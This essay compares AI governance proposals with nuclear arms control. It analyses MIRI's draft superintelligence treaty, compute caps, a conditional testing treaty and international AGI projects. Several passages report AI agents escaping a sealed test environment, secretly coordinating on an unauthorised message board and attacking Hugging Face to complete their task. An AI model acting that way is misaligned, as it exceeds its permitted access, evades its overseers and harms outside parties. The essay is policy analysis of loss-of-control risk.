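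### No test explosion

No event as plain as a first nuclear test would mark the arrival of AGI. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls this problem "threshold observability", meaning that governments may struggle to see when a rival is close to superintelligence.

Horowitz and Kahn add that the strategic value of AI is continuous, while that of a first nuclear weapon is closer to all or nothing. This makes small violations more tempting, because a state that secretly exceeds a compute limit by half gets a somewhat better model, while one that secretly makes half the plutonium for a bomb has no bomb. An AGI treaty could therefore face many of them. Most would matter little, but one could cross a threshold by producing a system that could rapidly improve itself, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

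The line between having and not having nuclear weapons is also less clear than it looks, as Israel and Japan show. Inspectors therefore measure plutonium and uranium instead of judging how close a country is to a bomb. Treaty drafters hope to use training compute in the same way, but 8 kg of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970, whereas a fixed amount of compute trains a more capable model every year.

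### The case against a nuclear template

A September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs argues that nuclear history can inspire rules for AI but cannot supply a template for them. It contends that the nuclear regime gets too much credit for its historical record, and that AI would be harder to govern in any case for technical reasons.

The essay largely agrees with Francis Gavin that pressure from powerful states often did more than the treaty to limit nuclear proliferation. It adds that Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, and that Argentina and Brazil gave theirs up after becoming democracies.

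The essay also attributes the 81 years without nuclear war partly to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing the full extent of Soviet nuclear forces there, and a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

This history is a good reason to expect less from treaties, but it doesn't clearly justify doing without one. If pressure from the superpowers did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, the United States and China could apply similar pressure to third countries developing AI, though they would have more trouble applying it to each other.

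A more serious problem with the comparison is that an AGI regime may be able to tolerate less failure than the nuclear one. The world has so far lived with several nuclear-armed states that the NPT did not stop. A treaty against loss of control could perform as well as the NPT and still fail at its main purpose, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be enough for a catastrophe. A treaty against misuse could probably still work if a few more actors acquired AGI, as the NPT has with nuclear weapons.

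According to the technical half of the essay, inspectors can track nuclear materials much more easily than the components of AI. Governments built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies with strong commercial motives are developing AI faster than governments can regulate it. AI is also entering almost every industry, whereas nuclear technology has relatively few uses. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian article about the essay, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

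Private ownership may be less of an obstacle than the essay implies. A government can order a company on its own territory to stop work much more easily than it can order a foreign army to do so, and chemical weapons inspectors have been visiting private factories since the 1990s. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework. If they are right, weak domestic laws could limit what a treaty achieves.

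Private ownership does change the attitude to spreading the technology. Gibbons contrasts AI companies with the US military, which aims for nuclear "surety", or keeping its weapons safe, secure and under its control. Soldiers guard the weapons and technical locks prevent unauthorised use. AI companies make money by offering their models to as many people as possible.

### Does a treaty need a disaster first?

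The Foreign Affairs essay also argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that advanced models left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed Washington, but they were far from most people's daily lives and caused no large-scale harm. The essay argues that they probably could not sustain political support for a lasting oversight system, but it also warns against waiting for something worse.

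Gibbons describes the best known of these incidents. In July, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents in what was meant to be a sealed environment. The agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They then found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would help them finish their task. Gibbons concludes that nuclear weapons seem much easier to keep under control than advanced AI.

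Hiroshima may be a less useful precedent than the essay suggests. The Baruch Plan failed within a few years of the bombing, and the NPT was not signed until 1968. Countries agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention without a germ attack that shocked the world as Hiroshima had. A public disaster is therefore not enough to produce a treaty, and is not always necessary, at least for a weapon that armies think they can do without.

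### What arms control can still offer

Most proposals that borrow from arms control adopt its methods without claiming that an AI model is like uranium. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a briefing from Finland's foreign affairs institute, draws on norms that make dangerous work shameful, communities of experts who supply technical knowledge, and reciprocal steps between rivals who still distrust each other. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, from a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes ideas about verification from the American-Soviet missile talks of the 1970s. It also proposes that an international organisation fund beneficial AI so that every signatory has a stake in the agreement.

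*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that norms against biological and chemical weapons can do some good even when countries break them. Despite the huge Soviet violation, only Syria had recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them. A similar stigma could badly hurt AGI projects, because they recruit from a small group of researchers who like to publish and often change jobs. Stigma would do less to stop a state that could assign scientists to secret work, as the Soviet Union did.

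Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an initiative for governments, AI companies and security experts to shape AI together before today's choices limit later ones. Acting early has an advantage over the nuclear precedent, since no country would have to dismantle an AGI it already had. But it also means negotiating before anyone can say exactly what a treaty should forbid or show the public what it would prevent.

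A narrower approach would regulate particular uses of AI. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball urges nuclear-armed states to formally commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also suggests talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI from escalating a nuclear crisis. Governments could adopt both measures without defining AGI or counting chips, but neither would stop anyone from building AGI.

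### A weapon that endangers its owner

A treaty against building a superintelligence that nobody could control may be easier to agree on than one against nuclear weapons, because countries would be giving up much less. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses something it could use, or at least threaten to use. An uncontrollable superintelligence would have no military value, because it would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to that country's enemies.

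A simple game shows how this changes the incentives. Suppose a government gives a score of 4 to being the only one with superintelligence, 3 to nobody having it, 2 to both sides having it, 1 to only its rival having it, and 0 to a catastrophe. In one version, everyone is certain that superintelligence can be controlled. In the other, there is a 50% chance that it cannot be controlled, no matter who builds it, and a second system adds no further danger. The table gives the government's average score for each choice.

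| The government's choice | Certain control, rival abstains | Certain control, rival builds | 50% chance of catastrophe, rival abstains | 50% chance of catastrophe, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Abstain | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

If control is certain, each side scores higher by building, whatever its rival does. Both sides therefore build and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had abstained. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a treaty has to overcome a constant temptation to cheat.

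With a 50% chance of catastrophe, a government that trusts its rival to abstain does better by abstaining too. If it expects the rival to build, it still does better by building, since it faces the danger anyway. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. The treaty then mainly has to reassure each side that the other is complying, and inspections are well suited to that.

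With these scores, mutual abstention holds as long as each government puts its chance of keeping control below 75%. If a catastrophe scored −10 instead of 0, they would abstain below about 93%. The argument therefore works if both governments have enough doubt that they could control superintelligence, even if neither is certain that it is uncontrollable.

Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The comparison conveys the danger well, but it is too optimistic in one respect, because a driver who swerves avoids the crash, while a country that stops building AI could still be destroyed by its rival's accident.

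### Why governments may not be convinced

But governments may expect to keep control of the AI they build. Kluth quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins," which makes sense only if the winner controls what it has built. Kimball reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems. That AI is much weaker than superintelligence, but governments would be unlikely to use it this way if they thought they were close to losing control of the technology. Experts also disagree about the risk of losing control, so a leader who wants to go ahead can find a qualified adviser who thinks it is safe.

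States have also built weapons despite the danger to their own people. The Soviet Union produced smallpox for military use although the disease spreads from person to person. In 1971, an outbreak in the Soviet port of Aralsk killed three people. It probably began with a weapons test, but the programme continued. Soviet planners could at least rely on vaccines to protect their population, while nobody has an equivalent defence against a rogue superintelligence.

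The argument is also much weaker for AGI than for ASI. An AGI about as capable as a good human professional might be fairly easy to supervise, and it would be extremely useful for cyberattacks, logistics and weapons design. A government could sincerely want to ban uncontrollable systems and still want to build the strongest controllable one. It would then be working as close as possible to the point where systems become uncontrollable, without knowing where that point is.

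Progress in safety research would gradually remove the shared interest in abstaining. A government convinced that it had learned to control superintelligence would be back in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a strong reason to leave the treaty and build first. It might be wrong, but its rivals would probably start building too without waiting to find out.

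## What would an AGI non-proliferation treaty say?

The most detailed draft so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. The draft has fifteen articles, each with notes on the older treaties behind it. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and don't expect governments to sign soon. The draft targets artificial superintelligence, but it would halt progress before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research, so in practice it would ban much AGI development too.

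### The promise and the two supervisors

Under Article I, each member promises not to develop or deploy ASI, not to let anyone in its territory do so, and not to permit work that brings ASI materially closer. This is modeled on Article I of the NPT, in which the nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others get the bomb. In MIRI's version, all members make the same promise, as in the BWC. It also requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop non-members from building ASI. Scher and colleagues think this duty is necessary because a single ASI built outside the agreement could be fatal.

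Article III treats members much less equally. It creates an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China and can admit others. The council sets policy, provides funding and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, reviews research and proposes changes to the limits. The council acts only by consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's board, which oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members and can outvote any one of them. The draft's prohibitions amount to a complete ban, but the draft divides countries into two classes, as the NPT does.

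*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would share power more widely than the two-country council. Its own council would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and would decide most matters by majority. Every country would also have a vote at a yearly conference. This is close to how the Chemical Weapons Convention works. The two-country council could probably act faster, and it would reassure the governments with the most to give up, but it would require every other country to accept rules it could not change.

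### Limits on training

Article IV bans anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft calls the Strict Threshold. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission, and smaller runs do not. For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, further training may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are low. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as the Strict Threshold, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, took about three times the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Those models would stay legal, partly because the weights of many are already public. If the agreement came into force in December 2026, companies could keep running their existing frontier models but could not train bigger successors.

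To get permission for a medium-sized run, a developer would have to submit all its training code, let inspectors see its data and estimate the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the data centre, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. So a French company training a medium-sized model in Paris would need both American and Chinese consent. The technical body could exempt medical tools, self-driving cars and other specialised systems, even above the Strict Threshold.

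The NPT and the BWC have no numerical limit of this kind, and the nearest equivalent in the CWC is its one-tonne limit on the most dangerous chemicals. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Seismologists on another continent could estimate the size of an explosion. A training run produces no signal as distinctive, so much of the draft deals with the chips.

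### Limits on chips

Article V gives members 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared and monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* says a cluster of that size is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory would have, so the rule would affect almost no households. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are connected to each other at very high speed or work on the same job.

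The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed with 8-bit numbers perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A small group could therefore secretly complete a run that needs permission, but a banned run would take too long to be practical. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the Strict Threshold in under three hours.

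Companies would still own their chips and could use them to run existing models. This resembles the NPT's treatment of nuclear reactors, which members declare to inspectors and continue to use. The CWC, by contrast, required members to destroy or convert their weapons factories. But Article IV of the NPT calls peaceful nuclear energy an inalienable right, while Article VII of MIRI's draft requires owners to switch off any set of chips if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing.

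Article VI extends the controls to chip factories and exports. Article III of the NPT allows nuclear exports under safeguards, but MIRI's draft would normally block all sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members. Even sales of chipmaking machines between members would need American and Chinese consent, because a country could join, build up an industry and then leave. Governments would have a strong reason to join, since non-members would find it hard to replace their chips.

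Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a member of the United Nations. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States.

### Limits on research

A cap on training would not hold for long if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less compute. Article VIII therefore restricts research on four subjects:

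- better training methods for general-purpose AI
- methods for spreading a training run across many small sites
- more powerful or efficient AI chips
- better ways of making those chips

The technical body would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest. Members could not fund, host, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

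The restrictions on research are the draft's biggest departure from the weapons treaties. The BWC forbids countries to develop biological weapons but lets them study dangerous germs, and the NPT puts no limit on physics research. For precedent, Scher and colleagues rely instead on national laws, above all the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. But in 1946 most of the people who understood bomb design had worked for governments, whereas Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend it only as necessary.

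The restriction would also be hard to apply. The sister text covers any improvement to frontier training methods that makes models more capable or more efficient. The November draft covers only those that would significantly raise capabilities "toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically cut the compute required. This would restrict less research, but officials would have to judge where a new idea might lead. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper on machine translation. Under MIRI's draft, they could plausibly have claimed the exemption for particular uses.

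### Disputes, amendments and withdrawal

Several of the remaining articles adapt the CWC. Article XI gives a member five days to answer an accusation, compared with ten under the CWC. Article X allows challenge inspections but reverses the CWC's voting rule, so an inspection goes ahead only if the whole council agrees. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, although each would also have its intelligence agencies watching the other. Article IX requires every member to set up an agency to police research at home. Article XII allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against anyone building ASI.

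Article XIV gives the two leading countries even more control. An amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it, and other members may only make suggestions. An amendment to the NPT, by contrast, binds only the members that ratify it. Under the sister text, any single member can block an amendment. Because AI changes quickly, Scher and colleagues also want a review conference every three years, compared with about every five for the NPT and the BWC.

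Article XV lets a country withdraw on the same grounds as the NPT and the CWC, a threat to its supreme interests. The country must give twelve months' notice instead of three, and during that year it must give up the means of building ASI by disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or handing them over to the council's control. This requirement is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, when it kept its reactor and plutonium.

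The clause might work against a small country but probably not against the United States or China, because a government determined to leave has little reason to dismantle its own data centres first. The council also needs the departing government's consent for its decisions until the twelve months end.

### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a shorter and in some ways stricter treaty. It would ban AI above a Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would have to regulate developers of AI between a Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, for example by requiring outside audits and risk estimates.

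Miotti's cap and MIRI's use the same number, but MIRI's applies to new training, while Miotti's also applies to possession and use, by both civilians and the military. Under Miotti's cap, companies would have to shut down GPT-4 and nearly every leading model since, and anyone who had downloaded a large open-weight model would have to delete it. This would deal with any danger from existing models, which MIRI's draft leaves in use, but it would be far more expensive, and governments could hardly enforce it against everyone who has a copy.

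The treaty follows the NPT closely. Its withdrawal clause is nearly the same, but requires six months' notice instead of three. Its parties would also promise to negotiate in good faith to end the AI arms race, a commitment modelled on Article VI of the NPT. The treaty also leaves the agency that would enforce the cap to future negotiations. It would come into force once any two countries had ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry.

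Miotti's definition of FLOP also leaves a loophole. It counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A company could argue that a training run in these formats contains hardly any of the operations that the treaty counts. MIRI's draft closes this loophole by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

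### A treaty that stops only what fails

Scholefield and colleagues end their review of other people's proposals with their own, a conditional AI safety treaty. Unlike the other two, it is a list of provisions rather than a full legal text. It would allow models above a compute threshold, but AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI, would have to test them at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government would have to ensure that its development paused. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management.

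The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, designed its proposal mainly to prevent loss of control and left out problems such as mass unemployment.

The conditional treaty is attractive mainly because it would put little burden on developers if their models were safe, but it depends on tests that nobody yet knows how to write. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that slightly rewording a question can change a model's results, and that the UK institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably no help to a bioterrorist, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

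Even good tests would miss some dangerous models. If the tests had a 90% chance of catching each dangerous model, and developers built five, there would be a 41% chance that at least one passed, assuming the errors were independent.

Testing also takes effect later than a cap on training, because an institute can only test a model that already exists. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

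The proposal also leaves open what should happen when test results are unclear. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, which would mean stopping the model if the institutes were unsure. But they also write that governments should pause a model if the institutes determine that its risk is unacceptable, which would mean letting the model continue if the institutes were unsure. With today's tests, many results would probably be unclear, so the choice of rule could decide whether the treaty stopped most frontier models or very few.

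Scholefield and colleagues do not define an unacceptable risk either. They point to the US nuclear regulator, which aims to keep the chance of damage to a new reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from long experience with pumps and valves, but no one has comparable data on loss of control.

The table compares the three proposals.

| | MIRI's agreement (2025) | Compute cap (2023) | Conditional treaty (2025) |
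|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | New training above the limit, research towards ASI, and ASI itself | Developing, possessing or using AI above the limit, and any AGI or ASI | Further development of models that safety institutes find unacceptably risky |
| Threshold for the ban | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of existing models) | 10²⁴ FLOP | None, since the ban depends on tests |
| Threshold for supervision | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | Left to the safety institutes |
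| Who decides | The United States and China, with a technical body | A yearly conference of members, later an agency | AI safety institutes |
| When the ban ends | When the United States and China agree to end it | When the agency has compelling evidence that it can build AGI and ASI safely | For each model, presumably when the institutes accept its risk |

Neither cap has an end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting theirs only when researchers have had several years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend) and agree that their methods would work on ASI. They think that could take decades. These conditions are in their commentary, not in the treaty's articles, so the two governments could ignore them. In Miotti's treaty, the agency that judges whether ASI is safe to build would also research how to control it, and might judge its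 own work too favorably.

### Why not simply ban AGI?

A treaty that banned AGI or ASI by name, without referring to FLOP, would be simpler, but it would have to define those terms, and inspectors would need to apply the definitions before any harm was done.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. The law has to act before the harm, but nobody can be sure a system meets this definition until the harm has happened. The essay recommends precise thresholds and strict liability, under which a developer who crosses a threshold is liable regardless of intent. It also predicts that companies would find ways around vague rules backed only by fines after the event.

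The essay is right about timing, but it overstates how much nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors. The NPT allows non-nuclear states to enrich uranium, and the Baruch Plan, which would have stopped them, failed.

Another option is to define the banned system by its abilities, which people can at least test. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar in the US Congress, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that it covers chatbots already on sale. The definition also includes AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, and there is no safe way to test for that. Miotti's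 separate ban on AGI covers human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" but does not say who decides whether a system qualifies.

MIRI's own definition of ASI, AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, would be just as hard to apply by itself. But Article II adds that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build ASI. MIRI's inspectors would therefore only have to establish how much compute a developer had used to train a model. They would not need to decide whether the model was superintelligent or, unlike inspectors under a ban based on purpose such as the BWC's, find out why it was trained.

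Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is much easier to predict, because a regulator can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

However, compute is only a rough guide to danger. A large weather-forecasting model could exceed the limit, while a small model that helps hackers might not. Models can also become more capable after training by using more compute to work through a problem. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count this extra compute. Some would add other measures, such as the amount and quality of training data, but these are harder to standardise.

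No one knows how much compute is dangerous. The treaty proposals would begin regulation at levels ranging from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti) to 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI). The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, and a 2023 order by President Biden used 10²⁶. These government thresholds can be higher because they trigger duties such as reporting, whereas several of the treaty proposals would stop development altogether above some level of compute.

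### When less compute is enough

Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as good as GPT-4 would have fitted under the Strict Threshold by about the end of 2025. One as good as Grok 4 would fit under it by early 2031, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's compute is right.

To keep the permitted level of capability the same, the technical body would have to lower both main limits each year, as the table shows.

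| Years after signing | Training limit (FLOP) | Limit on unmonitored chips (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

The limit would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so the limit would cover many home computers within about five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

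This is the main argument for the ban on research. If the ban slowed progress to a fifth of the present rate, the limit would take more than twelve years to fall to one H100. But progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress. A similar discovery could make the limits obsolete before the technical body learned of it.

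Existing AI models might also do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of contributing much, but that judgement is now more than a year old. Their agreement would let companies keep using any model that existed when it took effect, so the longer governments wait to sign, the more capable those models will be and the less the limits on training will achieve.

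### Who changes the numbers

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would test newly trained models to see whether the limits were still low enough, and propose changes. In urgent cases its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to relax the rules. It would stop one country from raising the limits on its own. But when algorithms are improving, a fixed limit becomes looser every year, and either country could keep it fixed by vetoing a reduction. A better rule might be to cut the limits automatically each year unless both countries agreed not to.

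Miotti's treaty would have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, but it has no rule for how they would vote. Once the agency existed, it would set the thresholds itself. Between yearly meetings, a fixed limit would in effect loosen by a factor of three. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, recommend revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would keep the loosening between revisions to about 20%. Diplomats would struggle to work that fast, so a technical body would probably have to set the thresholds.

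In the conditional treaty, the safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. Setting it too low would matter less there, because a harmless model above the threshold would face an audit instead of a ban. The institutes could start with a low threshold and revise it less often, so long as they had enough staff to test every model above it.

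## Who, if anyone, would still be allowed to build AGI?

Supporters of a global limit on AI training disagree about who, if anyone, may exceed it. Some would allow no exceptions, while others would exempt one international laboratory, a club of allied states, or the countries and companies already in the lead.

### Nobody, for now

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that nobody should build AGI until people know how to control it. He defines AGI as AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, at or above the level of the best humans. Developers could keep building what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of these properties. Examples include a self-driving car, which acts by itself but does only one thing, and a question-answering AI, which may know a great deal but does not act.

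Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft, and the speed of running a model at 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100 chips. He expects these caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but admits they would probably not prevent AGI unless they were much lower. He relies more on liability to prevent AGI. A company that built it would have to pay for any harm, regardless of fault, and its executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Licensing would come later, and developers of the most capable systems would have to guarantee safety and control before they started building.

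These penalties might well stop a company but would do little to stop a defence ministry, which doesn't expect its own country's courts to bankrupt it or jail its staff. The cap on training also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues estimate, a model trained at the cap today would have needed nearly seven times as much compute in March 2025, when Aguirre proposed the cap.

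Aguirre would let people reconsider the ban once they have the science to control AGI and have held a discussion that includes the whole world. He accepts that waiting would delay cures for diseases, but argues that almost everyone would still get the benefits in the end, whereas rushing could lose everything. About 60 million people die each year, so a long wait would leave many people out. But even if AGI could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay that cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused, because 1% of the world's population is about 82 million people.

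A ban could also end with a single permitted builder. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that MIRI's conditions for ending its agreement include a cautious, globally monitored AI project, and assumes that everyone else would stay under the old limits. Aguirre endorses a plan to put all frontier development in one international body, though he thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal.

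### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe a laboratory that would have a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Nobody outside MAGIC could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, the same limit as in the 2023 compute cap proposal, which Miotti also wrote. Cloud companies would refuse to host larger training runs, and member countries would block sales of AI chips to countries that did not join.

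MAGIC's scientists would work slowly. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, then among the best in the world, and look for provably safe designs with the same capabilities. They would try to build more capable models only after finding such designs. If they could not prove that a design was safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The site would have no internet connection, and contracts would forbid scientists who left to do similar work elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a location because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

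The plan is out of date in one respect, because anyone can now download a model better than GPT-4. If MAGIC opened with a safe equivalent of GPT-4, it could offer its members little for years except protection from one another's projects. If the proofs never came, the plan would in effect ban everyone from building AGI, and MAGIC would only do research.

Even good safety research could be dangerous if it leaked. For instance, MAGIC's scientists might find a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model, and someone outside could use the method to make a large model far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet results before sharing them, even with member countries. They also concede that putting all safety research in one place could slow it down, and would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which is close to what Bengio proposes. The argument for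 a single site is mostly about security. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that one large project may be cheaper to make safe than many small ones, if each additional frontier developer brings large risks from the start.

### A club of allies

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) proposes that a few allies build AGI together, with the United States holding most of the votes. The model is Intelsat, an organisation that several governments set up in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. The paper says the United States had the technology to build the network alone, but wanted partners because it hoped to win over developing countries during the Cold War. The United States negotiated with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and kept the talks out of the UN because it feared Soviet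 delays. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding members. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share intelligence as the Five Eyes, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, and Forethought hopes its absence would make it easier for China to join later.

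| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% (half split equally, half by population) |
| Later investors, including companies | Up to 23%, on sale in stages |

Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could not vote. The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree.

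The draft treaty attached to the plan omits the requirement for the founders' consent, which would badly weaken the partners. The United States would need only another 14.7% of the votes to reach two-thirds, and it could get them from later investors without any founder's support. If companies bought all the shares on sale, and the project counted only shares that can vote, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and would not need anyone else's.

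Members would need the project's approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside it, and would have to accept oversight showing that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they respected the same limit and did not attack its members. The rest would lose all trade in AI and AI-related products.

Unlike MAGIC, Intelsat for AGI would aim for speed. It would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. It hopes that a big lead would let the project pause for months at the most dangerous moments, though Forethought's earlier doubts about a merged Western project apply here too. *An international project to develop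 AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the plan, adds that its author has become more hesitant about the whole idea. He now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will be fairly muted, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

### The countries already in the lead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose leaving powerful AI with several "responsible states" and keeping it from terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They reject a moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid. They also reject an American monopoly because, they argue, China could see the data centre being used to pursue it from space and would attack rather than accept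 permanent inferiority. They rely on threats of sabotage to restrain the great powers and reserve non-proliferation for everyone weaker.

Their non-proliferation plan covers chips, weights and safeguards:

- Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check that the chips were still there, and officials would confirm that owners had really scrapped old ones.
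- Companies would guard model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. States would agree never to publish the weights of a model as good as an expert virologist.
- Companies would build their public models to detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't propose protecting model weights from a superpower, because that could take years and would drive out Chinese nationals, who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They expect China to cooperate against terrorists anyway, because it would be a target too. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons for much the same reason.

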